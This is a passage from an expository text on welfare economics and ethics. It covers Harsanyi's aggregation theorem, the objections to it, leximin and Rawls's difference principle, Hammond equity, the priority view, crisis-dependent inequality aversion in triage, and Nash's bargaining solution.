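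Rawls used a similar device but rejected both the equal probabilities and the averaging. Mongin and Pivato report a smaller change by Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra (2010), who treat lotteries over who one will be separately from lotteries over what will happen. This gives a sum of transformed utilities, f₁(U₁) + … + fₙ(Uₙ), which can give priority to the worse-off.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem does without the imaginary swapping of lives. He thought it told us less about the nature of morality than the impartial-observer theorem, but valued it for its weaker, "almost trivial" philosophical assumptions. The premises are:

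- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions.
- Society's preferences over the same lotteries also satisfy them.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society (Pareto indifference). If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

For any choice of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions, there are then positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that society's utility from every lottery p is

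W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The proof begins with Pareto indifference. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. Society's utility therefore depends only on the profile of expected utilities, and we can write W(p) = F(U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)).

If a coin toss decides between lotteries p and q, everyone's expected utility is halfway between its values under p and q. W is also halfway between its values, because society maximises expected utility too. The value of F at the midpoint between two profiles is therefore the average of its values at those profiles, and unequal odds give the corresponding weighted average. This means that an extra unit of utility for Ada adds the same amount to F wherever she and Ben start, so F is a weighted sum of utilities plus a constant. Pareto indifference alone would allow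 some weights to be zero or negative, but the strict part of the Pareto principle lets us choose positive ones.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a version of the argument that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose Ada and Ben could each receive a prize. Under one plan, both get their prizes if a coin lands heads and neither does if it lands tails. Under another, Ada gets hers on heads and Ben gets his on tails. Each has an even chance of a prize under either plan, so both are indifferent, and society must be too. This gives

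½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(Ada only) + ½W(Ben only).

If we set W(neither) to 0, then W(both) = W(Ada only) + W(Ben only), so the value of two prizes is the sum of their separate values.

The twins in the previous section faced the same pair of plans, and many people preferred the one that leaves them equal however the coin lands. Someone with that preference has to reject a premise of the theorem. She can, for example, keep the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain and drop it for lotteries. The economist Peter Diamond instead objected to the requirement that society satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, because they can make society indifferent between tossing a coin for a prize and handing it to someone.

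The premises also treat the probabilities as given, which is reasonable for a roulette wheel but not for a horse race, where people disagree about the odds. Suppose Ada thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and Ben thinks it is 0.2. If their expected utilities are added with equal weight, Ada's utility counts four times as much as Ben's if it rains and a quarter as much if it stays dry. But society's utility function for outcomes is the same whatever the weather. Mongin and Pivato show that if Ada and Ben have different utility functions but agree about at least one pair of options, the Pareto principle and expected utility are compatible only if their probabilities are identical.

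### What fixes the weights

We can see where the weights come from by giving each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and best outcome a utility of 1. Society compares two options. The first is certain to give Ada her best outcome and Ben his worst. The second is a lottery that gives both their best outcomes with probability w and both their worst otherwise. If society is indifferent between the two when w is 0.6, Ada's weight is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4.

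Ada's and Ben's preferences don't determine w. A society can set it at 0.5 or 0.9 and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises. Under relative utilitarianism, w is 0.5 because everyone's utilities are scaled to a range of the same length, but that scaling is an assumption beyond Harsanyi's premises.

The weights also depend on the units. If we multiply Ada's utilities by 10 and divide her weight by 10, every social ranking stays the same. Harsanyi later used this freedom to choose units that make all the weights equal. Mongin and Pivato object that no premise of the theorem justifies this choice, and prefer Harsanyi's earlier view that each observer has her own weights. Even with fixed units, the weights aren't always unique. If two people have identical utility functions, for instance, only the sum of their weights matters.

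Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a form of symmetry: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Ada is at level s and Ben at level t, and they trade places. Since the total must stay the same,

U_Ada(s) + U_Ben(t) = U_Ada(t) + U_Ben(s).

Rearranging gives U_Ada(s) − U_Ada(t) = U_Ben(s) − U_Ben(t), so moving between the same two levels of well-being changes both people's utilities by the same amount. This fixes the relative scale, but only if someone can tell when Ada and Ben are equally well off.

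### Ignoring each person's zero

In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers derived the sum rule without using lotteries. They required that the social ranking stay the same if we add a constant to each person's utilities, possibly a different one for each person (*independence of individual zeros*), or multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number. According to Mongin's statement of their result in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994), the sum rule is the only rule that meets this requirement together with the Pareto principle, symmetry and the conditions that make a rule welfarist.

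The proof for two people starts by supposing that (3, 1) ranks above (2, 2). If we subtract 1 from the first person's utility and add 1 to the second's in both profiles, the profiles become (2, 2) and (1, 3), so (2, 2) must rank above (1, 3). By symmetry, (1, 3) is as good as (3, 1), so (2, 2) ranks above (3, 1), which contradicts the assumption. Supposing that (2, 2) ranks above (3, 1) leads to the opposite contradiction by the same steps, so the two profiles must be equally good.

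The same argument works for any pair of utilities and shows that each profile is as good as an equal split of its total. Profiles with equal totals are therefore equally good, and a larger total is better by the Pareto principle, because splitting it equally gives both people more. With more than two people, we can apply the argument to two of them at a time and move all the utility to one person without making the profile better or worse. We can therefore rank any two profiles by their totals. The proof does not assume separability or continuity.

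Without symmetry, the remaining conditions permit unequal weights. Mongin points out that they even permit a rule that follows Ada's preferences and uses Ben's only when she is indifferent. Adding continuity would exclude that rule but still permit unequal weights.

Independence of individual zeros is easiest to accept when we can measure changes but not levels. In the swimming pool example, we could measure each person's benefit from a fixed starting point or from the worst site for that person, and the sum rule would put the pool at kilometre 2 either way. But if we know that Ben is worse off than Ada in (3, 1), the condition requires us to ignore this. Someone who thinks that the worse-off deserve priority would reject the condition for that reason. So the theorem is a good argument for the sum rule when planners can compare only gains and losses, but it is much weaker when they can also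 compare levels.

The lottery argument depends on the same condition. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) prove that a welfare ordering satisfies independence of individual zeros, with a common unit, exactly when it satisfies the independence condition of expected utility theory. Under expected utility theory's condition, giving two options the same chance of being replaced by a third doesn't change which is better.

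Suppose the profiles (3, 1) and (2, 2) each have a half chance of being replaced by (−1, 1). The expected utilities are then (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5), which expected utility theory requires society to rank in the same order as the original profiles. Doubling them gives (2, 2) and (1, 3). This doesn't affect the ranking, because we can undo it by giving both profiles a half chance of being replaced by (0, 0). Together, these steps subtract 1 from the first person's utility and add 1 to the second's in both profiles, as in the two-person proof. So if society's ranking of expected utility profiles follows expected utility theory, it can't depend on where each person's zero is set.

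### Sen's and Weymark's objection

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose between lotteries, and nothing in the theorem shows that they also measure well-being. The economist John Weymark added that the sum depends on how we represent preferences as numbers. For example, the cube of Ada's expected utility ranks lotteries exactly as her expected utility does. If we used cubes for everyone, society's utility would be a weighted sum of the cube roots of those numbers, rather than of the numbers themselves.

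Mongin and Pivato use money to illustrate the problem. Suppose Ada prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to $500 for certain. Then U(1000) − U(500) is greater than U(500) − U(0). This inequality only restates her choice. It doesn't show that the second $500 matters more to her than the first, because she may simply enjoy gambling.

It matters a great deal whether utility and well-being are the same thing. Suppose each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of her well-being, so that people are cautious about gambling with well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total utility is 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other has none, their total utility is 3.16. Harsanyi's formula therefore prefers the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same in both. In terms of well-being, the formula is the member of the power family with p = ½.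 Philosophers call this kind of view *prioritarianism*, because a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is.

Mongin and Pivato distinguish the claim that these utilities need not measure well-being, which Sen and Weymark established, from the claim that they do not, which needs separate evidence. In 1994, Mongin thought the experimental evidence largely counted against the view that these utilities measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another.

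### How far the replies succeed

Mongin answered another of Sen's objections, that Harsanyi's weights could change whenever people's utility functions did. A utilitarian doesn't change a person's weight because her preferences have changed. Mongin considered a rule that meets the conditions for welfarism on every possible combination of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions. He proved that if the rule's social preferences also satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, a single set of weights applies to every combination. Adding symmetry makes the weights equal.

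This answers the complaint about weights, but Mongin's rule starts from people's utility functions, not their preferences. Doubling the numbers in Ada's utility function can therefore change the social ranking even though her choices would stay the same. Someone still has to decide which numbers to use for her and explain why they measure what a utilitarian cares about. Mongin left that question open and thought only a normative claim could settle it.

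Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, took up the question by following a hint in Sen's criticism. They begin with a classical utilitarian who has a measure of each person's well-being, w₁, …, wₙ, and ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of these measures. They assume that each person prefers riskless outcomes in which her well-being is higher, but they assume nothing about how her well-being relates to her choices between lotteries. Their crucial assumption is that the utilitarian can extend her ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises.

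By Harsanyi's theorem, she must then also rank certain outcomes by a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. This second sum must be an increasing function of the first, because both give the same ranking. For two people,

f(w₁ + w₂) = g₁(w₁) + g₂(w₂),

where g₁(w₁) is the first person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility times her weight, and g₂(w₂) is the same for the second person. Suppose for simplicity that these functions have derivatives. Raising w₁ slightly shows that f′(w₁ + w₂) = g₁′(w₁). If we now vary w₂ and keep w₁ fixed, the right-hand side doesn't change, so the slope of f must be constant. All three functions are therefore straight lines with the same slope, and each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility equals her well-being except for its zero and scale.

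Anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must maximise a weighted sum of well-being, but the weights need not be equal. The proof also requires continuity and enough variety in people's situations or preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that unequal weights are a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

The argument shows that Harsanyi's theorem is relevant to utilitarianism, because a utilitarian can't consistently accept its premises and also hold that well-being and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility differ. In the square-root example, each person would rather have 4.5 units of well-being for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing, though the gamble has the higher expected well-being. If the utilitarian chooses the gamble for everyone because its expected well-being is higher, she overrides a unanimous preference.

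But the argument doesn't show that utilitarianism is true, and Fleurbaey and Mongin don't claim that it does. A prioritarian could use it too. Suppose she ranks risk-free outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's well-being and also accepts Harsanyi's premises. It follows by the same steps that each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. Her position and the utilitarian's are both consistent, but they disagree about how much risk people should accept with their own well-being.

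Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach the same conclusion in a different way. Given the other premises, utilitarianism corresponds to neutrality about risks to well-being and prioritarianism to caution about them. Completing Harsanyi's case would require showing that an even chance of doubling her well-being or losing all of it is exactly as good for a person as keeping what she has. The philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence, which is that symmetry about levels of well-being requires the same attitude to risk to be correct for everyone, and neutrality seems less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution. This is a reason to favour neutrality, but not a strong one, since the shared attitude could just as well be cautious.

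Another option is to deny that well-being comes in amounts until we choose a way to measure it. We may know that one box is bigger than another without knowing whether "twice as big" refers to its height or its volume. Broome and the philosopher Hilary Greaves suggest that gambles could provide the measure for well-being. If an apple for certain is exactly as good for someone as an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the apple's value to that person is halfway between the values of the other two. Utilitarianism is then correct partly because of what we decided to call an amount of well-being. Other measures, such as how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another, may give different answers.

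Even if we reject all of these replies, Harsanyi's theorem still implies that society's ranking of lotteries is given by a sum of separate terms, one for each person, whatever numbers we use for people's preferences. This is weaker than the sum rule, but it is another argument for the additive form that Debreu and Gorman derived from separability.

### The slavery of the talented

Moulin's strongest example against the sum rule is what he calls the "slavery of the talented". A simple economy shows how it arises. Two workers each have 20 hours to divide between work and leisure. An hour of work produces one unit of food, and they pool the food. Each needs food and leisure in equal amounts, so a worker's utility is the smaller of the two amounts. If they share equally, each works for 10 hours, eats 10 units of food and has a utility of 10. This outcome is optimal under all three rules, though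 under the sum rule any other division of the total utility of 20 is equally good.

Now one worker's productivity doubles:

| Rule | Talented worker's hours of work | Talented worker's utility | Other worker's hours of work | Other worker's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sum rule | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Nash product | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
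| Leximin | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 24 |

A unit of utility requires one unit of food and one hour of leisure. The talented worker could have produced two units of food in that hour, so a unit of utility for her uses three units of the group's food. The other worker could have produced only one, so a unit for him uses two. Maximising the sum therefore means giving utility to the other worker until he has no more hours to take off. The talented worker ends up worse off than before she became more productive. Maximising the Nash product leaves her utility unchanged, and leximin shares the gain equally.

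A utilitarian could reply that the example makes the sum rule look harsher than it usually is, because utility here has no diminishing returns. If well-being were the square root of the utility in the table, maximising its sum would give utilities of 8 and 18, but the talented worker would still lose from her talent. Within the power family, she gains only when p is negative, that is, when returns diminish faster than they do with a logarithm.

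A better reply comes from Harsanyi. Suppose neither worker knew which of them would become more productive, and each had an even chance. Each worker's expected utility would be 13.3 under the sum rule, 12.5 under the Nash product and 12 under leximin. Both would choose the sum rule, provided these numbers are their von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Anyone who rejects the sum rule must therefore be willing to overrule a choice both would have made before they knew their talents.

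The talented worker can answer that she never took part in such a draw. She knows her talent, and working alone for less than 7 hours would give her a utility of 13.3. All three rules leave her with less than that, so her complaint applies to the other two as well as to the sum rule.

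## The case for putting the worst-off first

When one of the two workers became twice as productive, only leximin shared the gain between them. Moulin gives a general reason. If leximin's best outcome gives everyone equal utility both before and after a change in the group's circumstances, the change must help everyone, hurt everyone or affect nobody. That guarantee doesn't hold when the group can't reach equality without waste, but it is part of leximin's appeal.

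*Maximin* is a simpler rule than leximin that ranks outcomes by the lowest utility alone. It ranks (1, 1) and (1, 100) equally because the lowest utility is 1 in both. A group following it could therefore choose the first profile even though the second is better for one person and no worse for the other, which violates the Pareto principle. Maximin can also give no guidance. Moulin describes a town that must site a waste dump along a road, where each person's utility is her distance from the dump. If people live all along the road, somebody will be right next to the dump wherever it goes, so the lowest utility is always 0. Leximin also compares the utilities of everyone else, so it selects the site where the population is thinnest.

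Leximin's tie-breaking can also determine how many people are saved. Suppose a lifeboat can take either two or three of five people, and each person gets a utility of 10 from a place in the boat and 1 from swimming. Sorted from lowest to highest, the utilities are (1, 1, 1, 10, 10) if two people are saved and (1, 1, 10, 10, 10) if three are. Maximin ranks these outcomes equally because the lowest utility is 1 in both, but leximin ranks saving three people higher because the third-lowest utility is higher.

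Both rules rank (12, 20) above the more equal (10, 10) because the worst-off person gets 12 instead of 10, so neither rule gives equality weight in itself.

### Rawls's difference principle

Rawls is the philosopher most people associate with this view, but he didn't propose applying leximin to utilities. His *difference principle* permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He measures advantage by shares of social primary goods. *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice* lists these as liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and self-respect. A separate principle, which takes precedence, gives everyone the same basic liberties. The difference principle also applies to a society's main institutions, not to individual decisions.

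Suppose Ada and Ben have the same income and opportunities, but Ben is less happy because he enjoys only expensive wine. Leximin on utilities counts Ben as worse off and would transfer money to him. The difference principle counts them as equally well off, which seems right. It gives the same answer if Ben is less happy because of chronic pain, which is harder to accept. Rawls counted health as a natural primary good, which institutions don't distribute directly.

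Rawls departs from utilitarianism in two ways, by maximising a minimum instead of a sum and by measuring primary goods instead of utility. One can accept either change without the other. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds neither of his arguments compelling, but accepts that the first shows that the sum is only one of many functions we might be morally required to maximise.

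Maximin is also a rule for individual choice under uncertainty, which tells a person to pick the option with the best worst case. Rawls used it in arguing that people who didn't know their place in society would reject the sum rule. Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) objected that the rule leads to absurd decisions. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York, because the flight to Chicago might crash. But this objection applies to the rule for individual choice. Rawls's *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) called that rule and the principle for distributing goods "two very different things" and defended the principle without relying on the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said that the rule can't justify the difference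 principle on its own.

### Hammond equity

The economist Peter Hammond found a condition on conflicts between two people that leads to leximin. Suppose two outcomes differ only for Ada and Ben, and Ada is worse off than Ben in both. If they disagree about which outcome is better, *Hammond equity* requires the group not to side with Ben. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) states it formally: x is at least as good as y whenever

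y_Ben > x_Ben > x_Ada > y_Ada

and everyone else has the same utility in both. A strict version makes x better than y. The transfer principle has the same form, but adds that Ada's and Ben's utilities must have the same total in x and y. Without that restriction, Ben can lose any amount for the sake of any gain to Ada. For example, strict Hammond equity ranks (2, 3) above (1, 100), although Ada gains 1 and Ben loses 97.

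d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, call the strict version "extremist". They prove that leximin is the only welfare ordering that satisfies it together with symmetry and the Pareto principle. The argument, which they credit to Hammond, needs neither separability nor any limit on which comparisons between people are meaningful.

It's easy to see how the proof works with two people. Suppose the lowest utility is higher in x than in y, and use symmetry to put Ada in the lower position in both. If Ben is at least as well off in x as in y, then x is better by the Pareto principle. If Ben is worse off in x, then Hammond equity applies and x is again better. (If x makes the two exactly equal, we first lower Ada's utility in x a little, apply Hammond equity, and then restore it by the Pareto principle.)

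The extension to larger groups is more surprising. Hammond equity mentions only conflicts between two people, but we can use it to rank (2, 3, 3) above (1, 100, 100), where Ada is in conflict with both Ben and Cleo. We split Ada's gain into pieces:

1. Raise Ada from 1 to 1.3 and lower Ben from 100 to 3, which gives (1.3, 3, 100).
2. Raise Ada from 1.3 to 1.6 and lower Cleo from 100 to 3, which gives (1.6, 3, 3).
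3. Raise Ada from 1.6 to 2, which gives (2, 3, 3).

The first two steps are improvements under Hammond equity, and the third is an improvement under the Pareto principle. The same argument works if Ada is in conflict with a million people, because we can split her gain into a million pieces. Hammond (1979) proved in *Equity in Two Person Situations* that several principles of equity extend from two people to the whole group in this way. Anyone who thinks Ada should prevail against Ben but not against a million people like him therefore has to reject Hammond equity even for two people.

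### When only levels are comparable

Hammond equity assumes most of what a critic of leximin would dispute. Another argument for leximin starts from the much weaker transfer principle, but it assumes that we can compare only people's utility levels, not the sizes of their gains.

In some problems, we can tell who is worse off but not by how much. Moulin gives the example of dividing six objects among three people, two each, when all three rank the possible pairs in the same way. Leximin can rank every division of the objects from this shared ranking, but the sum rule can't because there are no utility numbers to add.

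If only levels are comparable, applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's utility must leave the social ranking unchanged. In the earlier comparison of (2, 3) with (1, 100), one such transformation leaves 1, 2 and 3 unchanged and sends 100 to 4, which turns (1, 100) into (1, 4). Moving one unit from the better-off person to the worse-off one turns (1, 4) into (2, 3), so (2, 3) is better than (1, 4) by the transfer principle. Since the transformation can't change the ranking, (2, 3) is also better than (1, 100).

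The weak transfer principle, under which a transfer never makes things worse but need not make them better, leads to the same result with one more step. The same argument, now sending 100 to 3.5, shows that (1.5, 3) is at least as good as (1, 100). By the Pareto principle, (2, 3) is better than (1.5, 3), so it is also better than (1, 100).

The same steps work for any four utilities in this order, so they yield strict Hammond equity, and leximin follows. Moulin calls the result remarkable, and it is surprising that such a mild principle leads to absolute priority for the worst-off. But the argument works only because we agreed to treat a loss from 100 to 3 the same as a loss from 4 to 3. Someone who knows that Ben's loss is enormous has no reason to agree to this.

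d'Aspremont and Gevers show how little room the restriction leaves. Any increasing sequence of four utilities can become any other, so whichever way a group settles one conflict between a worse-off and a better-off person, it must settle all conflicts of that kind the same way. With separability, symmetry and the Pareto principle, the only possible rules are leximin and its mirror image, which starts with the best-off. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare this to Arrow's dictator, except that the dictator is now a position in the ranking of utilities instead of a particular person. They also doubt that comparing levels is any cheaper for a planner than comparing gains, and think it more natural to allow both. That seems right for most decisions, so I think this theorem supports leximin mainly in cases like the six objects.

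### Needs and tastes

A better defence of leximin for everyday decisions is that some utilities measure needs. The three people who live at kilometres 0, 2 and 10 might be choosing a site for a police station instead of a swimming pool. The sum rule would still put it at kilometre 2, which leaves the last resident 8 km away. Leximin puts it at kilometre 5, so nobody is more than 5 km away.

Moulin likes the sum rule for locating a pool but finds leximin more appealing for a police station. Living far from a pool is mostly a matter of taste, and people who choose an isolated house can reasonably bear the longer trip. But everyone needs the police, and equal access meets that need equally. The choice is harder for a fire station, because we want both equal access and the smallest expected loss of property.

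But suppose a thousand more people move to kilometre 2. Leximin leaves the police station where it is, and a thousand people travel 3 km so that one person can travel 5 km instead of 8. The argument from need justifies giving that person's distance more weight, but not ignoring the thousand.

Rawls considered a similar objection, in which a penny more or less for the worst-off decides whether everyone else gains a great deal. He replied that such cases were unrealistic given the rest of his theory. His reply may hold for a society's basic institutions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use leximin to decide where to put a police station.

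Leximin is discontinuous, which causes problems in practice. If two policies leave the worst-off person at almost the same level, a small error in measuring that level can reverse the ranking, regardless of how everyone else fares. Leximin also can't be represented by any real-valued welfare function. Suppose some function W did represent it. For any number a, leximin ranks (a, a + 2) above (a, a + 1), so there is a gap between their values of W. Raising a by any amount makes both profiles better than both of the old ones, so the gaps for different values of a never overlap. Each gap therefore contains a different rational number, which would require at least as many rational numbers as real numbers, a contradiction.

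### The priority view

Prioritarianism lies between the sum rule and leximin. The philosopher Derek Parfit called it the *priority view* and distinguished it from caring about equality. He compared the worse-off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, on the priority view, Ada's low level makes a benefit to her more important whether or not Ben is better off. If Ada has 10, lowering Ben from 20 to 10 does no good at all on this view, even though it makes them equal.

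Since a person's priority doesn't depend on anyone else's level, the view fits an additive welfare function with a concave g. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed the view into a method for evaluating government policies. An analyst estimates each person's well-being under each policy, applies g to it, and adds up the results. Adler favours the power family of functions, in which Atkinson's parameter ε sets how much priority the worse-off get.

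The priority view requires more information than leximin, because it compares both levels and gains, but it can then take into account how much people gain and how many of them there are:

| Rule | (2, 3) or (1, 100) | (2, 3, 3) or (1, 100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule (ε = 0) | (1, 100) | (1, 100, 100) |
| Nash product (ε = 1) | (1, 100) | (1, 100, 100) |
| ε = 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 100, 100) |
| Leximin | (2, 3) | (2, 3, 3) |

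With ε = 2, Ada's gain of 1 outweighs Ben's loss of 97, but not if Cleo also loses 97. Hammond equity rules out the second judgment.

However, counting everyone's gains also has a drawback. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon imagined that Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. We can't free him without interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, no matter how many people are watching. On the priority view, the interests of a large enough audience would outweigh Jones's, whatever the value of ε. Leximin requires us to rescue Jones, but it would also require this if he had only a slight itch and was still the worst-off.

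It would be nice to protect Jones without letting trivial gains to one person outweigh large gains to many. In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, Norihito Sakamoto shows why this is difficult. Take one person at 0 and 93 people at 1,000, and suppose we accept two principles:

- Raising the worst-off person by 10 is worth a loss of 1 to each of any number of well-off people.
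- Raising three people by 2 each is worth a loss of 1 to one other person.

If we apply the first principle three times, the worst-off person rises to 30 and the others fall to 997. We then apply the second principle 31 times, with a different three people gaining each time. The worst-off person falls to −1 and the others rise to 999. No step made things worse according to the principles, but everyone ends up worse off than at the start. Sakamoto's proof uses a similar sequence to show that no transitive ranking can satisfy two such principles and the Pareto principle.

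He finds that the principles become compatible if the second applies only when a large enough share of the population gains, and three people out of 94 might be too few. But the ranking then has to depend on population size in an odd way. For at least some pairs of policies, the better one for a town would not be the better one for two identical copies of the town. Suppose we require that copying the population never changes the ranking, and that for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some loss small enough that the gain outweighs it no matter how many better-off people bear it. Leximin is then the only ranking that also satisfies symmetry and the Pareto principle.

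Another way out is to apply the second principle only to people above some poverty line. This protects Jones while he is in agony and lets us add up gains among people who are doing reasonably well. But someone then has to choose the line, and people just above it will be treated very differently from people just below it.

### Letting the group's situation decide

Every rule in the power family, and leximin too, gives the same ranking if we multiply everyone's utility by 10, so it must make the same trade-offs for a desperate group as for a prosperous one. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, reject this because of how hospitals behave in emergencies. Doctors normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a crisis they often prioritize those most likely to survive. New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in a flu pandemic aimed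 to save the most lives. When Hurricane Katrina cut off a New Orleans hospital in 2005, the staff evacuated patients who could walk first and the critically ill last.

A rule that uses the average in a crisis and maximin in normal times can contradict itself. Suppose a crisis is any situation in which welfare is below 0.3. One patient has a 0.1 chance of survival and another has 0.5, and a single ventilator would double either patient's chance. If the planner assumes there is a crisis, she treats the stronger patient, and average survival is 0.55, so there is no crisis. If she assumes there is no crisis, she treats the weaker patient, and the lowest chance is 0.2, so there is one.

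Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that determines the rule to equal the level that the rule produces. In their simplest version, welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − v) · average + v · lowest.

Collective welfare, v, can be defined as a weighted average of the lowest utility and the average utility, where the weight on the lowest is v itself. The worst-off person therefore gets more weight as welfare rises. Solving v = v × lowest + (1 − v) × average gives v = average / (1 + average − lowest). When two patients need the same ventilator, treating the stronger patient scores 0.38 and treating the weaker one scores 0.30, so the stronger patient gets it.

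The main axiom is *increasing inequality aversion*. If society prefers an unequal outcome to one in which everyone has utility c, it must still prefer the unequal outcome after all utilities in both outcomes shrink by the same proportion. The other axioms are continuity, a weak form of the Pareto principle and two conditions on mixtures. If two outcomes are each better than everyone having c, so is any mixture of them. If an outcome is exactly as good as everyone having c, so is any mixture of that outcome with the one in which everyone has c.

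The rules that satisfy these axioms evaluate an outcome using a set of possible weights on people, and apply whichever weights give the lowest weighted total. If the set contains only equal weights, the rule takes the average, and if it contains all possible weights, the rule is maximin. As welfare rises, the set can grow but never shrinks.

In a larger example, there are enough ventilators for half the patients, and the survival chances are again 0.1 for vulnerable patients and 0.5 for the others, doubled by treatment:

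| Share of patients who are vulnerable | Who gets ventilators first | Average survival | Lowest survival | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stronger patients | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.441 |
| 10% | Vulnerable patients | 0.67 | 0.20 | **0.456** |
| 30% | Stronger patients | 0.63 | 0.10 | **0.412** |
| 30% | Vulnerable patients | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.389 |

The planner switches to treating stronger patients first when more than 18.75% of patients are vulnerable. If there are ventilators for only 30% of patients, she switches at 16.25%.

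This matches the direction of real triage rules, but varying inequality aversion explains only part of it. A planner who always put a weight of 0.43 on the lowest chance would make the same choices in the table. Her threshold would not change when the supply fell from 50% to 30%, so the new rule's contribution here is the shift from 18.75% to 16.25%. If there are too few ventilators for all the vulnerable patients, someone is left at 0.1 under either policy. Like maximin, the rule then ignores how many people are at that level, except through the average. Leximin would still treat as many vulnerable patients as possible.

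Echenique and colleagues also study the opposite axiom, under which society cares more about inequality when it is poorer. It may be better for two people to earn $50,000 each than for one to earn $95,000 and the other $25,000, because $25,000 is close to poverty. If we double all four incomes, the unequal outcome may be better. Indonesia followed this pattern in the financial crisis of the late 1990s, when it directed scholarships to the poorest students. One such rule is maximin until everyone reaches a threshold and the sum rule after that. The threshold is much like the poverty line that would protect Jones.

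Accepting both axioms restores the requirement that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number change nothing. A planner therefore has to decide whether hardship makes inequality more or less acceptable. Inequality seems more acceptable in triage, when an equal division would lead to deaths, and less acceptable in the income example, when inequality pushes someone into poverty.

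## The case for maximising the product of gains

The Nash product requires only a fixed zero for each person. The sum rule requires a common scale and leximin requires comparable levels, neither of which people's choices among lotteries provide. The mathematician John Nash arrived at the product in 1950 while studying bargaining, and economists later turned it into a rule for social welfare.

### Nash's bargaining theorem

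Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect to get from a deal when several deals would benefit both. His examples included an employer negotiating with a union and two nations trading. He assumed that both people are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. Each has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, with the utility of no deal set to zero. They can also agree to a lottery between deals, so the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its profiles.

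Nash looked for a rule that picks one profile from every feasible set, and he required four things of it:

- Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which deal the rule picks.
- No other feasible deal is better for both people.
- If swapping the two people leaves the feasible set unchanged, both get the same utility.
- If some deals become unavailable but the one the rule picked remains, the rule still picks it (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

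Nash's last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Economists also use that name for Arrow's fourth condition, which is a different requirement. Nash justified his condition by arguing that two people who would choose a deal from a large set should be willing to rule out some of the other deals in advance.

He proved that only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over having no deal. The proof starts with the profile that has the largest product and rescales both people's utilities so that this profile becomes (1, 1). No feasible profile can now have a total above 2. To see why, take a profile (1 + a, 1 + b) with a + b greater than 0. Going a small fraction t of the way towards it from (1, 1) gives the product

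(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab,

which is greater than 1 when t is small enough. But 1 was the largest product available.

The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line where utilities add up to 2. We can enclose it in a large square that has one side on this line and stays the same when the two people swap places. If everything in the square were feasible, the rule would have to pick (1, 1), because that is the only profile that gives both people the same utility and leaves no room for both to gain. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing the profiles that aren't feasible doesn't change the choice. Undoing the rescaling then gives the result for the original utilities.

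Nash illustrated the rule with a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine small objects between them and no money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, so the total would be larger but the product would be only 56. Handing over the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and increases Jack's by a quarter. Which deal has the larger product depends only on these proportions, so it doesn't matter that we measure Bill's and Jack's utilities in unrelated units.

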